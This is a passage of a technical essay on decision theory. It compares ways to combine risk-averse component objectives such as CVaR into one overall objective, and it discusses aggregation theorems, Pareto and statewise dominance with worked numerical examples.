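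Scoring the total violates even this weak form of Pareto. The following example adapts one in which Gustafsson and colleagues let a person exist in only one of the states:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1, either option | 1 | 0 |
| Component 2, option F | 1 | 7 |
| Component 2, option G | 9 | 1 |
| Total, option F | 2 | 7 |
| Total, option G | 10 | 1 |

Options F and G are equally good for component 1, and G is better for component 2 by stochastic dominance. But the worst total is 2 under F and 1 under G, so an overall objective that depends only on the worst total ranks F above G. CVaR at α = 0.5 gives the same ranking when there are two equally likely states.

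Gustafsson and colleagues place their theorem in a line of work on separability across both states and individuals, which includes a 2009 paper by Marc Fleurbaey and the 2015 paper by Mongin and Pivato.

### One prospect for all components

A more radical version of the theorem allows any shared attitude to risk, including CVaR. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016) assume that all individuals share one ranking of prospects, meaning lotteries for a single individual, and that their outcomes are directly comparable. For component objectives, this means that a speed level of 0.4 is as good as a safety level of 0.4, and that the same risk criterion applies to both.

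Three conditions connect this common criterion to the overall objective:

- Anteriority: if every component faces the same prospect under two lotteries, the overall objective ranks the lotteries equally.
- Reduction to Prospects: if all components are sure to end at the same level as one another, the overall objective ranks lotteries as the common criterion ranks the prospect that the components share.
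- Two-Stage Anonymity: if a coin toss decides between two lotteries, swapping the components' places in one of them makes no difference to the overall ranking.

These conditions determine the overall objective completely. Take a certain (1, 0), in which the first component gets 1 and the second gets 0.

1. A certain (1, 0) is the same as a fair coin toss with (1, 0) on both sides. By Two-Stage Anonymity, we can swap the components on one side, so it ranks equally with a toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1).
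2. In that toss, each component faces an even chance of 1 or 0. Each faces the same prospect in a toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0), so by Anteriority the two tosses rank equally.
3. In the toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0), the components always end at the same level. By Reduction to Prospects, its rank is that of an even chance of 1 or 0 under the common criterion.

The same steps work for any number of components n and any lottery L. The result is a pooled prospect, the average of the components' prospects P₁, …, Pₙ:

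p(L) = (1/n)(P₁ + … + Pₙ)

The average here mixes probabilities, not payoffs. The overall objective ranks lottery L above lottery M exactly when the common criterion ranks the pooled prospect p(L) above p(M). If the criterion is expected utility, the score of p(L) is the average of the components' expected utilities, which is Harsanyi's sum with equal weights. If the criterion is CVaR, the rule pools the prospects and then takes the CVaR of the result, rather than adding the components' CVaRs.

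The pooled prospect is the one a person would face with an equal chance of ending up in each individual's place. A commenter on *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (Gertler 2020), a forum post that shares a summary of the research, links this prospect to Harsanyi's "veil of ignorance". The commenter adds that the theorem is also compatible with John Rawls's principle of favouring the worst off, so it generalises both approaches and does not defend utilitarianism against Rawls. This seems right, because the three conditions determine how to extend an attitude to risk from one component to many, but they allow any such attitude.

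Pooling removes the conflict over how to rank X and Y. X pools to an even chance of 1 or 0, which has a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.5. Y pools to a sure 0.4, which has a CVaR of 0.4. Y is therefore better under the overall objective, as it is under both components. Y is also better in each state, since a certain (1, 0) pools to the same even chance as X.

But this agreement comes from ignoring differences that some people care about. A certain (1, 0), a toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0) all have the same pooled prospect. Diamond's argument about fair chances favours the toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) over the certain (1, 0). Others, following Roger Myerson, prefer the toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0) because the two individuals are sure to end up equal. McCarthy and colleagues regard ignoring both concerns as the distinguishing feature of a utilitarian rule. When such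 a rule combines a system's objectives, the correlation between them again cannot matter.

### Risk aversion becomes concern for the worst-off component

When outcomes are certain, the share of components at each level serves as that level's probability. The common attitude to risk therefore determines how the overall objective treats unequal results. Under the worst-case criterion, the overall objective ranks certain outcomes by the lowest component, and under CVaR it ranks them by the average of the worst-off fraction α. For example, four components at 1, 3, 8 and 9 have a pooled CVaR of 2 at α = 0.5, and the two highest components do not affect it.

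McCarthy and colleagues work through a rank-dependent criterion whose weights for four equally likely levels, from worst to best, are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. Applied to four components, it gives:

| Certain outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (5, 0, 1, 1) | 0.8125 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| (5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.3125 |

For the first two components, (1, 1) is better than (5, 0) when the other two are both 1, but worse when they are both 0. This is Allais's pattern with components in place of probabilities. McCarthy and colleagues observe that such rankings look egalitarian, since equality seems worth protecting only when everyone can share in it. They suggest that many apparently egalitarian judgments may really express attitudes to individual risk.

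Pooling also requires much more comparability between the scales than a weighted sum does. Over two equally likely years, the original reservoir plan has supply levels of 10 and 4 and protection levels of 2 and 9. The worst half of the pooled levels is 2 and 4, so the CVaR is 3. If an engineer moves the zero of the protection scale so that every protection result rises by 10, the pooled levels become 10, 4, 12 and 19. The worst half then consists entirely of supply results, and small improvements in protection no longer change the CVaR. In a weighted sum, the same move adds the same constant to every option's total and does not change the ranking.

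Scaling every component from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best would settle the matter by convention. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive a sum of utilities with this scaling, but they assume expected utility. In a pooled rule, the convention would also determine which component's bad results make up the tail.

### How pooling violates Pareto

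Suppose four components all evaluate lotteries by CVaR at α = 0.5. One component stays at 0 whatever happens. Lottery A gives each of the other three 0.4 for certain, and lottery B gives each of them 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 otherwise. Those three prefer B, which has a CVaR of 0.5 compared with 0.4 for A, and the fourth is indifferent.

| | Pooled chance of 0 | Rest of the pooled prospect | Pooled CVaR |
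|---|---|---|---|
| Three components face A | 1/4 | 0.4 with probability 3/4 | 0.2 |
| Three components face B | 7/16 | 1 with probability 9/16 | 0.125 |

The pooled rule chooses A, so it violates Strong Pareto. The component that stays at 0 has the same effect as the chance of 0 that reversed CVaR's ranking of A and B.

The rule can even violate ex ante Pareto by overriding a preference that every component shares. Suppose the fourth component gets a sure 0.01 whenever the others face B. All four components then prefer this modified B to A, but its pooled CVaR rises only to 0.13, below A's 0.2, so the rule still ranks A higher.

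Other criteria that violate independence cause similar trouble. Suppose m of n components face either prospect P or prospect P′, and the rest face Q in both cases. The pooled prospects are then

(m/n)P + (1 − m/n)Q and (m/n)P′ + (1 − m/n)Q.

If the m components prefer P to P′, Strong Pareto requires the overall objective to prefer the first mixture to the second. The independence axiom requires the same of the common criterion. Since m/n can be any fraction between 0 and 1 as the number of components varies, Strong Pareto implies independence for all such mixtures.

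McCarthy and colleagues prove both directions of the equivalence for matched versions of each axiom, and a mild continuity assumption extends it to mixtures in irrational proportions. They conclude that, given their three conditions, there is "no real normative difference between Pareto, separability, and independence". Someone who finds Pareto compelling can take this as an argument against non-expected-utility criteria, but someone who thinks such criteria are reasonable can take it as evidence that Pareto contains a hidden assumption about risk.

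These violations can occur only in comparisons that depend on the components' attitude to risk. If the common criterion respects stochastic dominance, the overall objective also respects it when one option dominates the other for every component. CVaR guarantees slightly less because it ignores improvements outside its tail, so a pooled rule that uses it might not rank the dominating option higher, but it never ranks that option lower. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so this guarantee does not cover them.

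### Statewise dominance can fail too

It would be natural to expect a rule that gives up Pareto to keep statewise dominance. McCarthy and colleagues show that it need not. Their example has two components and the same rank-dependent criterion, which gives a weight of 3/4 to the lower of two equally likely levels and 1/4 to the higher. The certain outcomes (−1, 3) and (−2, 6) both score 0, and (−1/8, −1/8) scores −1/8, so it ranks below both. A fair toss between (−1, 3) and (−2, 6) pools to −2, −1, 3 and 6, which scores

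(7 × −2 + 5 × −1 + 3 × 3 + 1 × 6)/16 = −1/4.

The overall objective therefore prefers a certain (−1/8, −1/8) to the toss, although either result of the toss would rank higher.

CVaR has the same problem. Here are two options with two equally likely states, at α = 0.5:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Score in state 1 | Score in state 2 | Pooled CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option S | (0.1, 0.1) | (5, 5) | 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 |
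| Option T | (0, 9) | (4, 9) | 0 | 4 | 2 |

S ranks higher in both states, but T ranks higher overall. The worst half of S's pooled prospect comes entirely from state 1, while the worst half of T's comes from component 1 in both states. The pooled tail can span components in one option and states in another, so the overall ranking can violate statewise dominance.

McCarthy and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, including a complete and continuous common criterion and a variable number of individuals, the overall objective can respect stochastic dominance only if the common criterion satisfies independence. So the pooled rule always gives a definite answer, but with CVaR it satisfies neither of the two principles, while adding the scores and scoring the total each satisfy one. The main reason to pool is that one believes its three conditions, especially the claim that a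 poor result in one component matters in the same way as a poor result in one state.

A weighted sum does reappear for small changes. Mark Machina's idea was that a smooth criterion resembles expected utility near any given lottery. McCarthy and colleagues extend this idea, showing that if the common criterion is smooth in this sense, the overall objective ranks small changes in probability by a sum of expected utilities. The utility function is the same for every component but depends on the lottery from which the changes start.

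For pooled CVaR, the formula with τ supplies this utility function, provided there is a single level at the edge of the tail. When three components face A and the fourth is at 0, that level is 0.4. The local utility function then assigns −0.4 to a payoff of 0 and 0.4 to payoffs of 0.4 and 1. If each of the three components switches from A to B with a small probability t, the pooled CVaR falls by 0.15t, because the switch adds a chance of getting 0 and the chance of getting 1 instead of 0.4 has no effect.

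### Preferences that can run in a circle

Another version keeps the weighted sum but gives up transitivity. It uses skew-symmetric bilinear preferences, a form that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed. A function φ(p, q) compares two lotteries directly instead of scoring each one separately, and p ranks above q when φ(p, q) is positive. "Skew-symmetric" means that φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q), and "bilinear" means that mixing either lottery with another mixes the values of φ in the same proportion. Expected utility is the special case φ(p, q) = U(p) − U(q).

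For example, suppose a component prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give the higher payoff when both are drawn independently. Lottery A pays 5 with probability 0.4 and 2 otherwise, and lottery B pays 4 with probability 0.6 and 1 otherwise. A sure 3 pays more than A 60% of the time, A pays more than B 64% of the time, and B pays more than the sure 3 60% of the time. The component therefore prefers the sure 3 to A, A to B, and B to the sure 3, so its preferences form a cycle.

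Fishburn and William Gehrlein (1987) and Arja Turunen-Red and John Weymark (1999) gave conditions under which the overall φ must be a weighted sum of the components' functions. A sum with positive weights respects Pareto, because if every φᵢ(p, q) is positive then so is their weighted sum. Felix Brandl and Felix Brandt (2020) studied preferences of this kind in work on Kenneth Arrow's conditions for collective choice.

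These results do not apply to CVaR, because it is not a skew-symmetric bilinear preference. If such a preference ties p with q, so that φ(p, q) = 0, it also ties their even mixture with q, because φ(½p + ½q, q) = ½φ(p, q) + ½φ(q, q) = 0. In the earlier example with losses, two lotteries each had an average loss of 3 over the worst half of cases, but their even mixture had an average loss of 3.25 over its worst half. CVaR therefore ranks the mixture below both lotteries, even though it ties them with each other.

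### Components that leave some options unranked

Completeness is easier to give up. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, keep independence and continuity but represent each component and the overall objective by separate sets of utility functions. Each ranks one lottery at least as high as another only if every function in its set does. If two functions in the set rank the lotteries in opposite orders, the lotteries are left unranked.

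If the overall objective ranks p at least as high as q whenever every component does, then each of its utility functions must be a weighted sum, with no negative weights, of one function from each component's set. This requires a technical condition, which holds if finitely many utility functions are enough to describe each component. Without it, some of the overall utilities may only be limits of such sums. If the overall objective only has to preserve ties, the sums can also include a second function from each component's set, with a negative weight.

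This suggests that a component could keep some of CVaR's caution without its reversals by using the two expected utilities that the CVaR formula gives at τ = 0.4 and τ = 1, and ranking two lotteries only when both agree. Such a component leaves A and B unranked, with or without the added chance of 0. A component that uses every τ ranks one lottery above another only when the first has at least as high a CVaR at every level α.

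A system that must choose still needs a way to complete the ranking. Danan and colleagues allow the overall objective to be either more or less complete than its components. When both τ = 0.4 and τ = 1 are available, each component leaves X and Y unranked. An overall objective that selects τ = 0.4 for both components prefers Y, while one that selects τ = 1 for both prefers X. Both overall objectives satisfy Pareto, so Pareto does not determine which one to select.

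Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, object that this freedom lets the overall objective discard considerations that the components share. They add a condition called Pareto*, under which the overall objective must not rank p at least as high as q if no component does. Unlike ordinary Pareto, this condition applies when some components prefer q and the rest leave the pair unranked.

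Pareto* has the converse effect to ordinary Pareto, provided that some outcome is better than another according to every utility function of every component. Every combination of one utility function from each component must then appear in the overall set as a weighted sum. With two components and two values of τ for each, there are four combinations, and the overall objective must include a weighted sum for each. Some of these sums favour X and others favour Y, so the overall objective must leave X and Y unranked. Kurata and Nakamura also show that when all components have the same set of utilities, Pareto and Pareto* together require the overall objective to have that set too. Pareto* preserves the components' indecision, which is useful for flagging a choice to a human operator but less useful for a controller that has to act.

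A version of the theorem also holds without continuity. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) keeps only the strong independence axiom and lets utilities be vectors instead of single numbers. The combination is still linear, and it is a sum when there are finitely many components and they satisfy all the paper's Pareto conditions.

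A delivery firm that gives safety absolute priority over speed fits this version. Suppose the expected utility of safety is (s, 0) and that of speed is (0, v), and the firm compares vectors by their first entry, using the second only to break ties. The sum is (s, v), so no gain in speed can make up for any loss of safety. A rule of strict priority can therefore satisfy Pareto and independence. Such a rule still cannot accommodate components that use CVaR, because they violate independence.

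### When the assumptions hold only approximately

Real systems rarely satisfy axioms exactly, so it matters whether a small violation has a small effect. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that this is true for violations of Pareto when the components and the overall objective all follow expected utility. Suppose that whenever every component ranks p at least as high as q, the overall utility of p is at most ε lower than that of q. Then some weighted sum of the components' utilities, with no negative weights, is within ε/2 of the overall utility for every lottery. The converse also holds.

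A simplified version of one of Nascimento's examples has three possible outcomes. One component assigns them utilities of 0, 1 and 1, and the other assigns 1, 0 and 0, so both rank the second and third outcomes equally. The overall utilities are 0, 0.9 and 1, which breaks that tie by 0.1. Giving the first component a weight of 0.95 and the second a weight of 0 produces 0, 0.95 and 0.95, all within 0.05 of the overall utilities. The factor of one half appears because the weighted sum can lie midway between the two overall utilities that should have been equal. If the overall utilities were 0, 0 and 1, the violation would be as large as the whole utility scale, and the theorem would guarantee nothing useful.

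The same approach gives an approximate way around the impossibility result for components that disagree about probabilities, even though an exact combination may not exist. If two components have different probabilities but their utility functions differ by at most ε/2, the average of their expected utilities is within ε/2 of a single expected utility that uses the first component's utility function and the average of the two sets of probabilities.

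Nascimento's theorem does not cover components that only approximately follow expected utility, but for CVaR a direct calculation bounds the difference from the average payoff. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the components' weights add up to 1. A component's average payoff is α times its CVaR plus (1 − α) times its average over the best 1 − α of cases. The average therefore exceeds the CVaR by at most 1 − α, and the weighted sum of the averages exceeds the weighted sum of the CVaRs by at most the same amount.

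Choosing the option with the highest weighted sum of CVaR scores lowers the weighted average payoff by at most 1 − α. At α = 0.9 the limit is 0.1. At α = 0.5 it is 0.5, and the earlier choice of a sure 0.01 for each component over option X comes close, with a loss of 0.49. At α = 0.05, a typical level for limiting rare disasters, the limit is 0.95, almost the whole scale. Conversely, if every component's CVaR score favors one option over another by more than 1 − α, a designer who ranks options by their weighted average payoff will favor the same option.

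## What can replace the plain sum, and at what cost?

When components use CVaR or the worst case and disagree about outcomes, a designer usually has to limit ex ante Pareto, give up statewise dominance, or change the components. Options X and Y illustrate these choices. There are two equally likely states. X gives the two components (1, 0) in one state and (0, 1) in the other, while Y gives them (0.4, 0.4) in both. Each component again uses CVaR at α = 0.5, which here equals its worst case.

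### Keeping Pareto by adding the scores

Adding the scores selects Y, by 0.8 to 0. Suppose the components are diverse and mixing two options with the same constant option never changes their overall order. Gajdos and colleagues prove that ex ante Pareto then requires the overall objective to be a weighted sum of the components' scores. Unlike the impossibility theorem, this result does not require the overall objective to satisfy the weak sure-thing principle.

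Without that principle, the overall objective has no complete ranking of results within a single state. Gajdos and colleagues suggest a partial substitute, which ranks one wet-year result above another only if it is better whatever happens in the dry year. This substitute is very weak when each component is scored by its worst case. Suppose the dry year is excellent for water supply and terrible for flood protection. Protection's score then depends only on the dry year, so supply's wet-year result decides the comparison. If the dry year is instead terrible for supply and excellent for protection, protection's wet-year result decides it. One wet-year result can therefore rank above another only if it is no worse for either component, so (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.4) remain unranked until the dry-year result is known.

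The sum violates statewise dominance even though each component satisfies it. Gajdos and colleagues describe this as holding society to a lower standard of rationality than its members. The violation may be acceptable if the scores matter in themselves, for example because each department of a firm must hold its own reserve against its own bad year. It is harder to accept if the scores are only a means of choosing good results.

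### Keeping dominance by scoring the total

Scoring the total selects X, by 1 to 0.8, although both components prefer Y. It does not override the components arbitrarily, however. The CVaR of a total payoff is never lower than the sum of the separate CVaRs, and the two are equal when a single event contains every component's worst cases. Suppose every component prefers option f to option g, and g has this property. Then

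CVaR of f's total ≥ sum of f's scores > sum of g's scores = CVaR of g's total.

The overall objective therefore ranks the options the same way as the components. It can rank them differently only if the option that the components rank lower has its bad results in different states, as X does.

A defence of scoring the total needs a reason to discount the components' agreement in such cases. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2010) offers one based on what people would prefer if they knew more. Its individuals follow expected utility. In one prospect, Ann gets 4 and Bob gets 0 if a coin lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. In the other, each gets 2 for certain. Both are indifferent before the toss, but if they knew how the coin would land, one would prefer the first prospect and the other the second. Fleurbaey argues that applying Pareto before the toss respects only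 their uninformed preferences, and that informed preferences should normally take precedence.

Both components prefer Y to X when the state is unknown, but they disagree once it is known, because the first does better under X in state 1 and the second does better under X in state 2. An impartial evaluator does not need to know the state to evaluate X, because one component always gets 1 and the other gets 0.

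A possible objection is that this argument fails for truly random events, which involve no hidden fact for anyone to be ignorant of. Fleurbaey replies that most practical risks come from ignorance, and that knowing the final state still means knowing more. The argument seems weaker for objectives than for people, because an evaluator may reasonably care whether supply or protection gets the 1. It also removes a reason to choose Y without giving a reason to choose X, so the choice then depends on how (1, 0) compares with (0.4, 0.4).

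### Pareto for equal risks

Fleurbaey keeps Pareto for options that give everyone the same result as one another in every state. The whole population then resembles one person taking a risk, and no one gains at another's expense. Together with statewise dominance, this is enough to determine most of the rule:

1. For each state, find the level e that would be just as good overall if every component had it. By dominance, replacing the actual results with e in every state leaves the option's overall rank unchanged.
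2. The components now face identical lotteries. By Pareto for equal risks, the overall objective ranks these lotteries as the components do.

For components that use the average, the overall score is therefore the average of e over the states. The same two steps work for components that share another criterion, such as CVaR. *Fair management of social risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2016) extends the method to individuals with different attitudes to risk. After the first step, their method finds the sure result that each individual considers as good as the lottery of equal levels, and then ranks those results.

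The choice between X and Y now depends on how the overall objective ranks unequal results that are certain:

| How to find e | X, in either state | Y, in either state | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two results | 0.5 | 0.4 | X |
| Average their square roots, then square | 0.25 | 0.4 | Y |
| Take the lower result | 0 | 0.4 | Y |

The first row is equivalent to scoring the total. In every row, X has the same e in both states, so CVaR has no risk left to penalise. A designer who dislikes X because one component always gets nothing can therefore choose Y without violating statewise dominance.

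Fleurbaey and Zuber give a further reason to restrict the Pareto principle to equal risks. Under the full principle, the correlation between people's results does not matter, so it also does not matter whether society as a whole faces any risk. The restricted principle avoids this problem because it applies only when everyone's results are equal and therefore perfectly correlated.

Concern for unequal results has a price, though, which Fleurbaey calls the separability challenge. Here is an adaptation of his example to two equally likely years, with components that use the average and results in the order supply, protection:

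| Plan | Wet year | Dry year | Average supply | Average protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Only supply varies | (4.1, 2) | (0.1, 2) | 2.1 | 2 |
| Both vary together | (2.9, 2.9) | (0.9, 0.9) | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The plan in which only supply varies seems better than the steady plan, because it improves supply's average and does not affect protection. The steady plan is better for both components than the plan in which both vary. But if the overall objective ranks each year's results by the lower of the two components, the plan in which both vary is better than the plan in which only supply varies, by 2.9 to 2 in the wet year and 0.9 to 0.1 in the dry year, and the three judgments form a cycle.

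The argument from informed preferences does not help here, because the components never agree for conflicting reasons. Either only one component faces a risk or both face the same risk. Fleurbaey proves that if Pareto also applies in these cases, statewise dominance again implies a weighted sum of expected utilities. If we reject Pareto in these cases, a component can influence a choice that does not affect it. If the components are people, the welfare of past generations could then be relevant to decisions about future risks.

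When the components use CVaR, applying CVaR to the plain total avoids this difficulty. A component with a constant result adds the same amount to the total in every state, so it cannot change the order of two options. If only one component is risky, the CVaR of the total gives the same ranking as the CVaR of that component.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) give a different reason for discounting some unanimous preferences. They consider individuals who regard several probability distributions as plausible. An individual "unambiguously" prefers f to g if f has the higher expected utility under all of those distributions. Danan and colleagues require the overall objective to respect unanimous preferences only when those preferences are unambiguous.

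CVaR fits this framework through its multiple-prior form, and at α = 0.5 its set of priors contains every distribution over the two states. Across these distributions, the first component's expected payoff from X ranges from 0 to 1, while its payoff from Y is always 0.4. Both components prefer Y, but neither does so unambiguously, so the overall objective does not have to prefer Y.

The restriction seems well founded here because the two components prefer Y on the basis of opposite distributions. No single distribution can support both preferences, since each state would need a probability below 0.4. Danan and colleagues discuss a related condition, no-betting Pareto, proposed by Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler. It requires such a distribution to exist, and it too allows the overall objective to choose X.

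*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) examines this kind of agreement for opposite reasons. It usually arises because people have different beliefs, but it can also arise from a shared set of beliefs. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) study the Pareto* condition for individuals with imprecise beliefs. In most cases, the condition makes the overall ranking of outcomes follow that of a single individual. They attribute this result to individuals reaching the same judgment using different distributions from the same set.

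If all components use the same forecast and the same α, the CVaR of the total respects every unanimous preference that is unambiguous. If f has a higher expected payoff than g for every component under every distribution that CVaR minimizes over, then f also has a higher expected total under each of those distributions, so its lowest expected total is higher too.

This changes if the components differ in caution. Danan and colleagues prove that the overall objective may use only distributions in the plausible set of every component with a positive weight. The set for CVaR shrinks as α rises, so if one component uses α = 0.05 and another uses α = 0.5, the CVaR of the total must use an α of at least 0.5, which makes it no more cautious than the less cautious component.

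A similar problem arises for governments that disagree about a forecast. In an example from *Robust Social Decisions*, France puts the probability of severe warming under some policy between 10% and 50%, and Britain puts it between 40% and 60%. A joint decision may then use only probabilities from 40% to 50%, where the two ranges overlap. If France's range were 10% to 30%, there would be no overlap, and the rule would have to give one country no weight.

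For this reason, Danan and colleagues also propose a weaker principle, common-taste Pareto. It applies only if all individuals rank the two options' possible outcomes, and mixtures of those outcomes, in the same way. Under this principle, the joint decision can use any probability between 10% and 60%, even if the two ranges do not overlap, and the CVaR of the total can use any α from 0.05 upwards. For supply and protection, the principle applies to two options if every possible result is either (1, 1) or (0, 0). It does not apply to X and Y, because the components rank (1, 0) and (0, 1) differently.

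Under both principles, the utility of an outcome must be a weighted sum of the components' utilities, but the overall objective does not have to be as cautious as the components. Suppose supply has a weight of 0.3 and protection 0.7. X then totals 0.3 in one state and 0.7 in the other, while Y totals 0.4 in both. An overall objective that takes the worst case chooses Y, and one that takes the midpoint between the worst and best cases chooses X. The overall objective could even consider only the best case, although both components consider only the worst.

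### Taking the lowest score

Another approach is the minimum rule mentioned earlier, which takes the lowest score over all components and chooses Y. It always respects ex ante Pareto, and it satisfies statewise dominance when the components are worst-case.

This works only for special components, and the conflict already reappears at α = 0.9. Zuber, citing Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi, notes that such rules are not possible in general.

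The rule ignores every gain that does not raise the lowest number. It ranks a certain (0.4, 0.4) equally with a certain (0.4, 50), which violates Strong Pareto, and above a certain (0.39, 50). Like pooling, it requires the components' scales to be comparable.

We can count the other gains by breaking ties. For each option, we list all the numbers in the grid of components and states from lowest to highest. The better option is the one with the higher number at the first place where the lists differ. The list for X is 0, 0, 1, 1 and the list for Y is 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, so Y is better.

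If the components rank their own results in the same way, this rule satisfies both Strong Pareto and strict statewise dominance, because adding the same numbers to two lists never changes which list is better. We can therefore replace the results of one component or one state at a time, and each comparison gives the same ranking as it would for that component or state alone.

Zuber's theorem does not apply to the rule because the rule's ranking is not continuous. The smallest loss at the bottom outweighs any gain higher up, and an extremely unlikely state counts as much as a likely one. If the states are equally likely, a sum of exponential utilities approaches this ranking as the degree of caution θ increases without limit. The rule therefore resembles an extreme form of expected utility more than an alternative to it.

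### Components that differ only in beliefs or caution

In *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions* (2011), Hervé Crès, Itzhak Gilboa and Nicolas Vieille studied components that all rank outcomes alike. Zuber reports that they showed multiple-prior preferences can be combined consistently in this case.

Suppose two forecasters assess a project that earns 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. One puts the probability of success between 0.3 and 0.5, and the other between 0.5 and 0.9. Their lowest expected profits are 3 and 5, which average 4. If we instead average the forecasts, the probability of success lies between 0.4 and 0.7, so the lowest expected profit is again 4. Adding the scores is therefore the same as using one combined set of forecasts, which satisfies statewise dominance. X and Y lack this property because no single distribution can produce both components' scores for the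 same total.

Averaging may still be a poor way to combine forecasts. Mongin and Pivato (2016) object in *Social preference under twofold uncertainty* that people often have different private information, which an average does not use properly. Suppose two forecasters both start from a probability of 50%, and each then receives independent evidence that raises it to 70%. Their average is 70%, but combining the evidence gives about 84%.

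A designer could make supply and protection fit this approach by giving both components the same total in each state and letting them differ only in α. Both would then prefer X, but this amounts to scoring the total with more than one level of caution.

In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), Shiri Alon and Gabi Gayer allow components to rank outcomes differently but require each to follow expected utility. The overall objective has a multiple-prior preference. According to Danan and colleagues, this objective must respect the components' agreement on an option if each would still prefer that option under any other component's probabilities.

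Suppose the first component gives state 1 a probability of 0.3, and the second gives it a probability of 0.7. For each component, the expected utility of X is 0.3 and that of Y is 0.4, so both prefer Y. But with the other's probabilities, each would have an expected utility of 0.7 from X and prefer it. The condition therefore does not require the overall objective to choose Y. With equal weights, X has the higher total in both states, so an overall objective that adds the utilities and ranks options by their lowest expected total chooses X.

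### Making the components follow expected utility

A designer who wants to keep both principles can replace CVaR with an expected-utility criterion. The choice between X and Y then depends on the criterion. If each component uses the exponential utility −exp(−θx), the sum of their utilities is higher for X when θ is below about 0.82 and higher for Y when θ is above it. In both cases the components agree with the overall objective.

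The exponential utility still penalises bad outcomes, but the component no longer ranks options by the average of their worst cases. If that average is what matters, for example because a regulator limits it, the replacement does not solve the original problem.

The impossibility theorems can also be used to argue that CVaR was the wrong criterion, but that argument depends on the theorems' assumptions, which include full ex ante Pareto. Anyone who thinks that some unanimous preferences are spurious has a reason to reject that assumption, and so need not give up CVaR.

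### Should a shared attitude to risk bind the overall objective?

Philosophers disagree about a similar question for people. Lara Buchak defends risk-weighted expected utility, a rank-dependent theory in which a rational person may give extra weight to worse outcomes. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak uses it to argue that the interests of relatively worse-off people matter more. Like Harsanyi and Rawls, Buchak asks what people would choose if they did not know their place in society. If they should avoid risk, they would choose a distribution that favours the worse off. Buchak's view lies between Harsanyi's sum, which counts everyone's benefits equally, and Rawls's priority for the worst off.

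Suppose the worse-off of two people has a weight of 3/4 and the other has 1/4. Nebel compares the distributions (2, 2) and (4, 0). With these weights, the first scores 2 and the second scores 1, so the equal distribution is better even though both total 4.

Uncertain options are harder. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that Buchak's method leads to choices that override the unanimous preferences of rational individuals, and to choices that guarantee a worse distribution. An equal chance of having anyone's place leads naturally to the pooled-prospect rule, which has both problems. Here is a new example of the first, with two equally likely states and the earlier weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16 for four equally likely levels:

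| Option | Ann | Bob | Pooled score | Score if we rank each state first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 for certain | 7.1 for certain | 3.28 | 3.28 |
| Risky | 7 or 0 | 7 for certain | 3.94 | 3.06 |

Ann values the risky option at 1.75, so she prefers the safe one. Bob also prefers the safe one, but the pooled rule chooses the risky option. The second problem arose earlier, when the pooled rule ranked the toss between (−1, 3) and (−2, 6) below an outcome worse than either result of the toss.

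Nebel concludes that these results undermine Buchak's argument for weighting people by rank. They do not rule out the weights themselves, because there are other ways to extend them to uncertain options. The last column of the table shows one, which applies the weights of 3/4 and 1/4 first to the distribution in each state and then to the two states. This method always satisfies statewise dominance, and here its ranking also matches Ann and Bob's preferences.

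But the overall score can conflict with a preference that Ann and Bob share. Suppose they would otherwise each get 2 for certain. A new option gives Ann an even chance of 5 or 1.1, which is worth 2.075 to her, and gives Bob 2.05 for certain. Both prefer the new option, but its overall score is only 1.70.

Another objection concerns the choice from behind the veil. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) argues that Buchak's assumption of an equal chance of being anyone is untenable, and so is a hypothesis her defence depends on. He concludes that her theory fails for one of her most important cases, Rawls's question of distribution.

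So far, Ann and Bob have had the same attitude to risk. Simon Blessenohl's *Risk Attitudes and Social Choice* (2020) is about people whose attitudes differ, which can cause the same conflict. Suppose a cautious person gives the worse of two equally likely results a weight of 3/4, and a bold person gives it 1/4. In the table, the cautious person's result comes first.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Cautious person's score | Bold person's score |
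|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious person takes the risk | (4.1, 2.1) | (0.1, 2.1) | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Bold person takes the risk | (2, 4) | (2, 0) | 2 | 3 |

Both want the bold person to take the risk. But an impartial evaluator does not care who gets which result, and in each state the first option's distribution is better by 0.1 at every rank. Statewise dominance therefore favours the first option.

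If both people have expected-utility preferences, the evaluator can avoid this conflict by adding their utilities. But if those utilities curve differently, (2, 4) and (4, 2) may not be equally good. The evaluator is then no longer impartial about the raw results, which may be hard to justify if those results measure welfare.

These arguments do not show that a shared attitude to risk should always constrain the overall objective. The reason to let it do so is largely respect for people's judgments about their own lives. That reason does not apply to a component objective, because a designer chose its risk criterion, so overriding that criterion seems easier to justify than overriding people's judgments. The designer may still have a good reason to keep it, for example if extreme outcomes on each objective cause separate harm.

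### The rules compared

| Rule | Choice between X and Y | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
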